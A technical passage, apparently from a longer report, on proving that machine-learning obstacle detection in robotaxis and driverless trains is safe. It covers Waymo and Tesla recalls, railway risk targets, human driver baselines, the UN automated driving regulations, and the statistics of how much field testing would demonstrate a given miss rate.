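Waymo issued another recall after a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic. According to the company's filing, as described in AutoSpies' blog post *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. As in Tempe, the system did not use something it had already observed. The fault could lie in tracking, if the system lost the officer, or in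 planning, if it dropped the instruction.

### Tesla: poor visibility without a timely warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) automates much of the driving but relies on a human to supervise it. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD recognises when conditions such as glare or fog impair its cameras' view. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

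In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact, according to a passage quoted in Briefly's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall*. If NHTSA is right, the system failed to recognise that its detections had become unreliable. A warning that late leaves the driver with the same problem as the operator in Tempe, who had a fraction of a second to react.

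Tesla began work on an update in 2024, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far the cars had driven in glare or fog.

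### How much does a good crash record show?

Waymo defends its safety mainly by citing its overall crash record. The company claims 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. GovTech reports that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025.

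Such percentages depend on the human baseline. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and drive equally far on both. Their average is 2.5. A fleet that drove only on freeways and had one injury crash per million miles would appear 60% safer than human drivers, although it was no safer than they were on freeways. A fair comparison needs matching roads, areas and times of day.

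Crash rates are also hard to compare because people do not report every minor crash to the police, whereas a robotaxi company may record even light contact. Researchers can adjust the human rate upwards to allow for this, but too large an adjustment makes the fleet look safer than it is. But a moderate error would still leave most of the reduction that Waymo reports. If the true human rate were a quarter lower than the company assumed, an 80% reduction would become about 73%.

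A percentage reduction in crashes is also less certain when it is based on few crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 24 pedestrian crashes over the same distance and the fleet had two. That is a 92% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 99%. With 240 expected crashes and 20 observed, the reduction would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 87% to 95%. Serious crashes are rarer than minor ones, so results for them are usually less certain.

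A crash count does not show whether better perception could have prevented each crash. In January 2026, a nine-year-old ran out between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car travelling at 27 km/h braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. A car braking at 7 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay needs about 6 m to stop from that speed, so even with perfect detection it could not stop in time for a child who appeared closer than that. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the crash (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026).

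A crash count also leaves out dangerous behaviour that ends without a collision. Waymo's school bus fault of autumn 2025 caused no crashes, so it did not worsen the company's crash rate.

Waymo's record applies to its own sensors, software, maps and remote staff on the roads where it operates. The fleet can behave differently after an update, but the total still includes miles driven before it. The record is weaker evidence for another company's car, and it cannot show that a train, which has a much longer stopping distance, would detect a person in time.

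### Release in stages, monitoring and public risk

Developers can limit the harm from an unknown fault by releasing software to a few vehicles first and adding more if no problem appears. Field testing continues at each stage. Waymo used this approach for the school bus fix, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

A small first stage of a software rollout can easily miss a rare fault. If new software fails at one stopped school bus in 50 and the first group of cars meets 30 stopped buses, there is a 55% chance of no failures. Waymo's faulty update was dated 20 August, but the first known violation came more than a month later, after the update's wide release.

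Monitoring must also find failures that the vehicle does not detect. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them illegally, and by December 2025 the school district had reported 19 such incidents involving Waymo cars, according to KSAT. These recordings provide ground truth, which railways could similarly get from cameras at platforms and level crossings.

Incomplete information weakens monitoring. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA found Tesla may be under-reporting crashes in poor visibility. Briefly reports that NHTSA also did not know which cars had received Tesla's update. Without that information, investigators cannot properly compare crash rates before and after the update.

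Staged release and monitoring still expose the public to faults that the developer has not found. While Waymo worked on a fix, the Austin school district said in a statement quoted by GovTech, "We cannot allow Waymo to continue endangering our students." It asked Waymo to stop operating during the morning and afternoon school runs. Schoolchildren had not agreed to be part of a test, and they would bear much of the harm if the fix failed.

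Waymo replied that its sensors could still detect people while a car passed a bus, and that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that record is sound, withdrawing the whole fleet could lead to more injuries, because people would take some of those trips in human-driven cars. But the district asked only for a pause at certain hours. Waymo knew of a specific fault that occurred in a predictable place and time, so a temporary restriction would have reduced the risk with far fewer drawbacks than stopping the service. The company later used similar restrictions for flooded roads and freeways, but its recall report on school buses lists none.

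## What must be shown before approval?

To get approval for a driverless train or car, the manufacturer must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Railway engineers have not agreed how many missed obstacles that allows. The rules that the United Nations adopted for road vehicles in 2026 require a safety case instead of relying on a fixed number. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

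### Three ways to accept a railway risk

On European main lines, an obstacle detector would count as part of a train's control and signalling equipment. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) explains that developers would therefore have to assess the detector under Regulation 402/2013, the European Union's common method for evaluating railway risks. The regulation allows three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable, and developers may combine them.

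One way to show that a system is safe is to follow a code of practice (an established set of rules, such as a safety standard). This suits conventional equipment, but Thomas and Conrad (2025) find in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that there are no generally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in railways or any other industry.

Developers can also compare the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use. The older system must still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. The two candidates for comparison are driverless metros and human train drivers. Driverless metros have a long record, but they run on protected track, so Thomas and Conrad would adopt only some of their safety targets.

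The remaining way is explicit risk estimation, in which engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would happen and how severe it would be, then derive a target for each function from that. Thomas and Conrad list three typical goals for perception. The system must recognise dangerous objects in the space the train will pass through, recognise people there and in the area beside the train where the airflow could pull them in, and avoid unjustified emergency braking. A component that detected every person would therefore still fail if it stopped the train for shadows.

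### How many missed obstacles are tolerable?

For driverless freight trains, Gleirscher and colleagues propose that the detector should report a clear track when an obstacle is present no more than once per 10 million hours. This tolerable hazard rate corresponds to safety integrity level 3 (SIL3) on a four-level scale. Interlockings, which prevent conflicting train routes, must meet SIL4, the strictest level.

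Gleirscher and colleagues justify SIL3 by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They add that a more detailed study by ATO-Risk, a German research project, confirmed this assessment. The argument is reasonable for people on board, but a person on the track is in no less danger from a freight train. A freight train could also hit a bus at a level crossing.

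Other analyses reach different targets. Thomas and Conrad cite work by Braband and colleagues that assigns automated driving functions levels from SIL1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL3. The safe.trAIn project considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for its regional train, which for obstacle detection means missing one obstacle in a hundred.

The freight target counts misses per hour and the safe.trAIn target counts them per obstacle, so comparing them requires knowing how often obstacles appear. If a train meets f obstacles per hour and the encounter miss rate is m, the number of missed obstacles per hour is

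H = f × m.

The table applies this to three assumed obstacle frequencies.

| Obstacles on the track | Miss rate allowed by the freight target | Missed obstacles at a 1% miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One per 100 hours | 0.001% | One per 10,000 hours |
| One per 1,000 hours | 0.01% | One per 100,000 hours |
| One per 100,000 hours | 1% | One per 10 million hours |

The two targets are equivalent only if a train meets an obstacle once every 100,000 hours. If obstacles are more common, the freight target is stricter. A fenced line and a line with many open crossings could therefore need very different detectors to reach the same hourly rate. Thomas and Conrad expect that good data on obstacle frequency might justify much looser perception targets, if authorities and the public accepted them.

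A target per obstacle is easier to test than a target per hour because engineers can stage encounters with obstacles. Demonstrating a rate of one miss in 10 million hours by driving alone would take impractically long. But to estimate how many people a railway would hit in a year, an authority would still have to multiply a 1% target per obstacle by the obstacle frequency on the line.

### The human driver as a yardstick

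Comparing the machine with a human driver seems to avoid having to choose a number. Railways already accept the risk of human drivers, so a component that detects obstacles at least as well should also be acceptable. Tagiew and Balaji argue that the regulation permits this comparison because it requires similar functions and interfaces, not identical ones. They report a consensus that ordinary colour cameras are similar enough to the human eye. If a train uses a sensor that is not similar enough, developers must show at least the same level of safety by another comparison or another of the three methods.

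The comparison covers only the functions that engineers list. Drivers also notice things that an obstacle detector is not designed to detect. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska) gives the example of the sound of a breaking rail. A driverless railway would need other equipment or more frequent track inspections to find the break.

Researchers have measured how far away drivers detect objects, but under very different conditions. The table lists some of the published distances that Tagiew and Balaji collected.

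| Object | Conditions | Distance at detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person in a safety jacket | German field tests, day | 400 m (median) |
| Car | German field tests, day | 300 m (median) |
| Person without a safety jacket | German field tests, day | 240 m (median) |
| Car, or person with or without a jacket | German field tests, night | Under 60 m (median) |
| 2 m² rectangle, 8% contrast | German field tests, day | 500 m (median) |
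| 0.4 m² rectangle, 8% contrast | German field tests, day | 240 m (median) |
| 2 m² rectangle, 30% contrast | German field tests, night | 180 m (median) |
| Adult-sized dummy, 1.88 m | Russian field tests, good visibility | 323 m (mean), 147 to 600 m |
| Child-sized dummy, 1.28 m | Russian field tests, good visibility | 186 m (mean), 106 to 320 m |
| Tree, at 50 to 70 km/h | Japanese accident records | 60 m (median), 50 to 130 m |
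| Fallen rock, at 20 to 120 km/h | Japanese accident records | 30 m (median), 7 to 100 m |

By day, a driver can detect a person from much farther away than the Dutch train described earlier, whose camera pair detected a mannequin in a reflective vest at 50 m. The figures are not quite comparable, because the human figure is a median, so half of detections happen closer, while the Dutch figure is meant to be a distance at which detection is consistent. Even so, the shortest detection distance for an adult in the Russian tests was almost three times the Dutch range.

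At night the advantage largely disappears. A driver who first sees a person at 60 m could stop the Dutch train only if it were travelling at about 38 km/h or less. By day, a person without a jacket is visible at a median of 240 m, and the Dutch train needs 247 m to stop from 80 km/h, so more than half of drivers would see that person too late to stop.

The Japanese distances are much shorter, partly because they come from accident records, which leave out drivers who saw the rock early and stopped. Tagiew and Balaji also warn that data from other countries may not meet the regulation's requirement for similar operating and environmental conditions.

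Detecting an obstacle often does not prevent a collision. According to Tagiew and Balaji, a statistical study of accident data from an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024 found that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% in all conditions. Because the region is undisclosed, an authority cannot check whether its speeds, crossings and trains resemble those on the line where a driverless train would run.

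If a miss means any obstacle detected too late for the train to stop, drivers fail in about 72% of these cases even in good visibility. Many of these failures probably have little to do with eyesight. When someone steps onto the track 30 m in front of a fast train, neither a driver nor a machine can prevent the collision. No component could meet the 1% target if such cases counted as misses, so an authority must decide which encounters count before comparing a machine with a driver.

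A low human score could also lead an authority to accept a poor detector. A component with infrared cameras might avoid more collisions than drivers at night and fewer by day, yet match their overall figure of 12%. The people it hit by day would include some a driver would have avoided. Comparing the component with drivers separately for each condition would reveal this.

Some analyses assume a human error rate of one per 1,000 hours. Thomas and Conrad call this approach simplistic and say that it would lead to comparatively demanding targets, while the accident data suggest less demanding ones. Human error rates are usually measured per task, such as responding to a signal, so converting them to errors per hour requires knowing how often the task arises. A German working group is preparing a specification of human performance, DIN SPEC 91516, that may settle some of these questions.

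### 711 reactions and no count of misses

The German research project ATO-Sense measured train drivers' reactions directly. Its dataset, which Tagiew and Balaji describe, contains 711 reactions by 43 qualified train drivers in two simulators. The Technical University of Berlin recorded 287 reactions from 18 drivers, and the German Aerospace Center recorded 424 from 25.

The drivers had to sound the horn when they saw a cube on or near the track. The cubes were 90 or 180 cm wide and either orange, like a German railway safety jacket, or a less conspicuous brown. The simulated trains ran at 40, 100 or 160 km/h, and each cube appeared about 800 m ahead, which a train at 160 km/h would cover in 18 seconds. For each reaction, the dataset gives the time since the cube appeared and the distance and time left before the train would reach it.

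Tagiew and Balaji consider reaction time the most informative of these measures, because the researchers knew exactly when each cube appeared. On a real line, an obstacle may become visible gradually, so it is uncertain when to start timing. Distance is easy to compare with a train's stopping distance, but it is a poor measure when someone suddenly steps onto the track.

The experiments were easier than real driving in several ways. The drivers knew what to look for, and the cubes appeared only on straight, nearly level track. In one set of runs, drivers met eight cubes in about 31 km, whereas a driver in service might not see an obstacle for months. The simulators also showed the cubes at different sizes. When a 90 cm cube first appeared at the German Aerospace Center, it looked about 1.8 times as wide as in Berlin, and about as wide as a real cube 460 m away. Researchers should therefore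 not combine the two sets of reaction times without allowing for this difference.

The most serious gap is that neither the project report nor the cleaned data give how many cubes drivers missed. The planned routes contained 17 cubes for each Berlin driver and 18 for each driver at the German Aerospace Center. If all 43 drivers had completed their routes, they would have passed 756 cubes, 45 more than the number of recorded reactions.

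However, those 45 are not necessarily misses. At the German Aerospace Center, the missing entries are spread almost evenly over all the cubes on a route, which suggests that whole runs are missing. In Berlin, some of the largest gaps are for big orange cubes at 40 km/h, which drivers were least likely to overlook. Tagiew and Balaji mention various shortcomings during the experiments, and some recordings may have failed.

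The dataset does not count misses, so an authority cannot use it to calculate a human miss rate or decide whether a detector that misses 1% of obstacles is better or worse than a driver. The average reaction time can also mislead. Suppose one driver sees all 100 cubes after an average of 3 seconds, while another sees 90 after an average of 2.5 seconds and misses the ten hardest to see. The second driver has the faster average but would have hit ten obstacles.

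Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving the miss rate from the raw recordings in the dataset or from new experiments. For now, the 711 reactions can help set a target for how quickly a component should report an obstacle, but not for how reliably.

### The UN rules for road vehicles

Road regulators also use human performance as the standard. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) adopted rules for automated driving systems. These systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. In the January draft, the human driver used for comparison also had to be "careful", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

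There are two regulations because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, or gives notice that it cannot.

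Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to do so about a month after the vote. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

Both regulations combine several kinds of evidence:

| Requirement | What the manufacturer must do |
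| --- | --- |
| Safety management system | Identify and control risks from development to service, with regular audits |
| Safety case | Show with evidence that the system can safely perform the whole driving task |
| Credible simulation | Show that virtual tests are realistic enough to support the conclusions |
| Track and road tests | Test the real vehicle in controlled conditions and in traffic |
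| Reporting after release | Monitor vehicles in service, store safety data and report on performance |

The law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* stresses that no single testing method is sufficient. This is sensible given the failures on public roads. The Tempe crash involved a failure of safety management, and only monitoring after release could catch the school bus fault in Waymo's update.

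The rules leave the main pass criteria open. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft global regulation as taking a "safety assurance" approach instead of relying on explicit performance metrics. The safety case must therefore justify how far away the component must detect a pedestrian, how often it may miss one and how many test encounters are enough. The "competent and careful" standard does not settle these questions, because careful drivers also fail to see some pedestrians at night.

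This flexibility is useful because a fixed detection range would be too short for a freeway and unnecessarily long for a car park shuttle, and manufacturers might tune their systems to pass a fixed test. But two authorities could accept different miss rates for similar vehicles. Countries can reduce that risk by adding detail. China, for example, is preparing a national regulation with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

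Much of what a manufacturer must show depends on what an assessor can check. A guidance document to accompany the regulations, which explains the requirements but adds no new ones, was still under revision in September 2026. One proposal for it, *ADS* (2026) from the engineering standards body SAE, would let assessors name situations that the manufacturer did not test and ask for evidence on them. An assessor could, for instance, ask for tests with a person lying on the road if the manufacturer had used only standing dummies.

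Assessors would also run their own confirmatory tests. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let them use simulation and choose situations inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. SAE proposes that these tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's tests, except for real-world tests that nobody can repeat exactly. For those, an assessor has to rely on the manufacturer's recordings, which makes an independent record of the obstacles especially important.

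GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that the manufacturer repeat any confirmatory test that appears to show a failure. If the results agree, the manufacturer would correct the fault, and if they differ, the manufacturer and assessor would discuss why. This works well for a fault that appears every time. But if a component misses a pedestrian in one run out of 20, a single repeat has a 95% chance of succeeding, which would not show that the assessor's result was wrong. The manufacturer and assessor should therefore agree on the number of repeats in advance.

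The international motoring federation FIA supports the regulations but calls them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework". In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its representative Stefano Ammirati argues that the true test will be experience in operation. He is right about unknown faults, but finding them in operation puts the public at some risk.

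### What the safety standards ask of field tests

Manufacturers can use technical standards to build a safety case. EN 50129, the European standard for the safety case of electronic railway signalling systems, requires tests under operating conditions before acceptance. However, Haxthausen and colleagues point out that neither EN 50129 nor its companion standards explain how to verify or validate machine learning. Developers who follow EN 50129 must therefore test the installed equipment without guidance on which obstacles and weather conditions to include or how many encounters to test.

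ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working detector that fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Developers must test the system in the dangerous situations they know about and search for unknown ones. Driving on real roads is one way to find these, because a test team can stage only the situations it has thought of.

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, adds a life cycle with four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Each phase produces evidence for the safety argument, and field results belong mainly in the last. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) note in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the specification does not set the AI safety requirements a system must meet. Developers therefore have to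 choose and defend their own threshold for missed obstacles.

ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the safety case for the whole system, from sensing to vehicle control. It requires developers to define the operational design domain and explain how they have reduced the risk from each autonomous function. It also covers safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case hold in tests and in service. For example, if a safety case assumes at most one late detection per 1,000 encounters, an operator could track late detections and reopen the case if the rate exceeds that limit.

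Haxthausen and colleagues applied ANSI/UL 4600 to a train controller they had designed on paper. They concluded that assessors could certify freight trains, metros and trams of this design, but not high-speed passenger trains, because obstacle detection was reliable only up to 120 km/h. They assume the train can run autonomously by day and night in any weather. The poor results in the dark described earlier make that assumption hard to accept without field evidence.

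One reason to rely on such evidence is that the usual software checks reveal little about a neural network. Under safety standards, developers normally measure how much of the program code their tests have run. But nearly all of a neural network's code runs for every image, so a single random picture can achieve high coverage, as Thomas and Conrad explain. The important differences are in the network's parameters, which engineers cannot trace to individual requirements.

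Thomas and Conrad therefore favour dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, an idea they take from Schleiss and colleagues. One part might be "a standing adult, 50 to 100 m away, on straight track, in light rain by day". For each part, developers would state what the component must do, check that the training data include those conditions and run separate tests. Field tests could then show which parts are supported by real evidence. However, the number of parts grows quickly. Five distances, five kinds of weather, three light levels, four track layouts and ten kinds of obstacle already make 3,000 combinations.

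Even with such tests, Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach only a low safety integrity level. They would add other sensors, conventional software and monitoring to reach a higher level.

### How safe.trAIn built its argument

The safe.trAIn project tried to put these ideas into a safety case for a driverless regional train. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, led the work and used Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the claims and evidence supporting it. For example, a claim that the train detects obstacles safely might be supported by a claim that the network works in fog, which might be supported by a minimum score in fog and test results.

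The team used the method of Schnitzer and colleagues described earlier, which sets requirements for each AI safety concern. They listed 22 concerns and assigned the requirements to stages of development. Experts had to choose many of the thresholds because it is often unclear how a particular score affects the safety of the whole train.

The evidence needed depends on the concern. Each time developers retrain the network, automated tests can measure its robustness or find errors in the data. Reviews and documents can show that the team chose its data sources and network design carefully. To check for hardware problems, engineers run the network on the train's actual computer and measure how long it takes to run.

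Field testing deals with a concern that Zeller and Schnitzer call "operational data issues". They propose running the component on a test track or in shadow mode during normal service. This would expose faults such as dirty lenses or unexpected compression that a laboratory dataset may not contain. They do not specify how many encounters would be enough.

Zeller and Schnitzer are open about the parts of the argument that the project could not complete:

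| Concern | What was missing |
| --- | --- |
| Problems with synthetic data | Proof that the difference between real and synthetic data was small enough |
| Unreliability in rare, difficult cases | Ways to find these cases and to recognise unfamiliar scenes reliably in service |
| Uncertainty | The project did not address it |
| Data drift | Methods existed, but the project had not applied them to the train |

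These gaps matter because they concern the situations where laboratory results are least reliable. Fraunhofer IKS developed PROWL, a method for detecting objects outside the operational design domain, but detecting some unfamiliar objects does not show that the component will recognise every unfamiliar scene.

The meaning of "obstacle" might change over time, because a train may stay in service for decades and the vehicles that people take over level crossings do change. Zeller and Schnitzer dismissed this concern as irrelevant. They argue, correctly, that people will not evolve during the life of a train, but this does not account for changes in vehicles.

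German technical inspection organisations, known as TÜVs, took part in the project and prepared what Fraunhofer IKS calls a "conceptual assessment". Zeller and Schnitzer also report that the project created and assessed an example safety case, limited to certain functions and AI-specific questions. Neither account gives the assessors' conclusions, so other manufacturers cannot learn from either whether the assessors accepted the 1% target, how they judged the four gaps or how much field evidence they would want before a real train ran without a driver.

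## How much field testing would demonstrate the required safety?

A few hundred varied encounters can show that a perception component misses no more than one or two obstacles in a hundred. But no practical field test can show a rate as low as one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, because that would take thousands of years of testing. Researchers have proposed several ways to shorten the test, but each replaces some of the missing evidence with an assumption.

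### Hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of no failure in T hours is then e^(−rT). To support a claim that the rate is below r, engineers choose T so that a system with a rate of exactly r would have only a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r.

If the system finishes the test without a failure, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r. The 95% is the minimum share of such tests in which a system with a failure rate of r or higher would fail at least once, rather than the probability that this system is safe.

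The target proposed for driverless freight trains, one failure in 10 million hours, therefore requires 30 million hours of testing without a failure. One train running day and night would need about 3,400 years, and 100 trains 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

Even if all 9.75 hours of the Dutch trial counted as failure-free, they would show only that the failure rate was below 3/9.75, or about 0.31 per hour. That limit is about three million times the freight target. The trial was not designed to prove a failure rate. Braakman and colleagues list its aims as gaining experience with the technology, giving feedback to its developers and improving the specifications.

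### Counting encounters instead

Staged encounters provide evidence much faster than hours of running, most of which contain no obstacle. If the component misses each obstacle with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a component detects a mannequin in all ten runs of a trial, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 26%. A component that misses a quarter of all obstacles could therefore still detect the mannequin in all ten runs.

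If the component misses k obstacles in n encounters, engineers add up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k misses, and look for the n at which the total falls to 5%:

Σ C(n, i) mⁱ (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, for i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters from n. The table gives the number of encounters needed.

| Miss rate to demonstrate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
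| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At most 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Field testing could feasibly demonstrate the 1% target from safe.trAIn. If each approach takes ten minutes, including the time to reset the train and the obstacle, the 299 encounters would take about 50 hours. The freight target is much harder to demonstrate. On a line with one obstacle per 1,000 hours, it allows a miss rate of 0.01%. Demonstrating that rate would take almost 30,000 encounters, or 5,000 hours at the same pace, which is still far less than 30 million hours.

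A component also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true miss rate of 1%, half the 2% limit, has a 22% chance of completing 149 encounters without a miss. One with a true miss rate of 0.1% has an 86% chance.

The team must also choose the number of encounters before the test. Suppose it plans 149 encounters but extends the test to 236 if one miss occurs. A component with a miss rate of exactly 2% then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.5%.

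### The RAND calculation for cars

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. It treats each mile as a separate trial and uses the same formula as for encounters.

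American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars did not exceed this rate, they would have to drive 275 million miles, or about 440 million km, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

The distances are shorter for injuries and crashes, which are more common, and longer for more demanding claims:

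| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Actual rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is actually 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

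The first row is a minimum because it assumes a perfect record. The second requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty of a count is inversely proportional to its square root, which gives (1.96/0.2)² = 96. The third gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, that distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

All these figures are based on the assumptions that the failure rate is constant, that failures in different miles are independent, and that the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the last assumption is optimistic. The death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matched the 2013 rate might be less safe than later human drivers.

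Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that test driving alone cannot demonstrate a low fatality rate before release, still holds. Their 12.5-year estimate now looks dated, since Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. However, those miles cover many software versions, and Waymo drove some of them after opening its service to the public.

### Why repeated runs count for less

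The calculations above assume that each encounter is independent of the others. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) accepts this assumption as reasonable when demands on a system are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Driving repeatedly towards the same mannequin in one afternoon does not meet those conditions. The clothing, ballast, light and dirt on the lens stay almost the same, so a detector that finds the mannequin on the first run will probably find it on the next 14.

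A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much the extra runs are worth. Suppose a team makes n runs in all, with k runs in each set-up, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs in the same set-up. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent runs that would give about as much information, is

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Take 150 runs without a miss, made up of ten set-ups with 15 runs each:

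| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Highest miss rate still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 150 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 62.5 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 18.75 | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If runs in the same set-up always have the same result, the 150 runs provide no more evidence than ten. ρ can't be estimated from a test without any misses, so it is safer to count set-ups instead of runs. Changing the obstacle, its position and the conditions after each run makes better use of track time. Some repetition is still useful for checking whether the detector misses a particular obstacle only some of the time.

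Failures can also cluster over time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons: a vehicle may remain in conditions that its software cannot handle, one failure may corrupt the software's internal state, or the surroundings may become steadily more difficult. Their model has two quantities, the overall probability of failure x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of n runs without a failure is then

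(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If runs are independent, it again takes 149 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 2%. If half of all failures are immediately followed by another, it takes 292, and if 90% are, it takes about 1,460. Clustered failures leave longer gaps between clusters, so the same number of failure-free runs is weaker evidence of a low failure rate.

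A long record without failures can reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who, before testing, is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and who wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor suspects that test results may be correlated, the lowest confidence they can justify rises at first but eventually falls as successes accumulate, because the tests may be too easy or the team may be overlooking failures. A few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence that results don't cluster.

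This result assumes the most pessimistic beliefs that fit what the assessor knows, so confidence need not fall in practice. But both explanations could apply to the Dutch trial, which used a mannequin in a reflective vest and for which no search of the video for missed obstacles was reported.

### Why a software change weakens earlier evidence

A confidence limit applies only to the software version tested. Retraining a neural network changes parameters throughout the network, so a new version may detect branches better but miss people whom the old one found. The Dutch team updated its software during the tests, so even the 9.75 hours cover more than one version.

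Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, that every software update, possibly weekly, and any change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a failure may force a redesign that makes the earlier data obsolete. If a detector misses an obstacle in encounter 120 of 149 and the team retrains it, the new version needs 149 encounters of its own without a miss to support the same claim.

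Restarting field testing after every change is safe but expensive, and sometimes excessive. For example, correcting the text on the driver's display should not affect detection. Keeping the old results requires an argument that the change could not have made the component worse, which is hard to make for a retrained network without new tests.

### Giving credit for what engineers already know

Conservative Bayesian inference shortens a test by counting evidence from before the test. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor describes their initial beliefs about the failure rate as a complete probability distribution, which few assessors can justify, and updates it with the test results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask only for a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal", and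 then use the least favourable distribution that fits that belief.

Let ε be the failure rate that the designers aimed for, θ the initial confidence that they achieved it, p the higher rate that the test must rule out and c the confidence required at the end. In the worst case, the system either just meets its goal, with probability θ, or has a rate just above p. The distance or time needed without a failure is approximately

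n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's question, with a design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The table gives their results for 10% and 90% initial confidence, along with other values from the same method. The last column is for a railway test that must show a miss rate of at most 2%, with a design goal of 0.02%.

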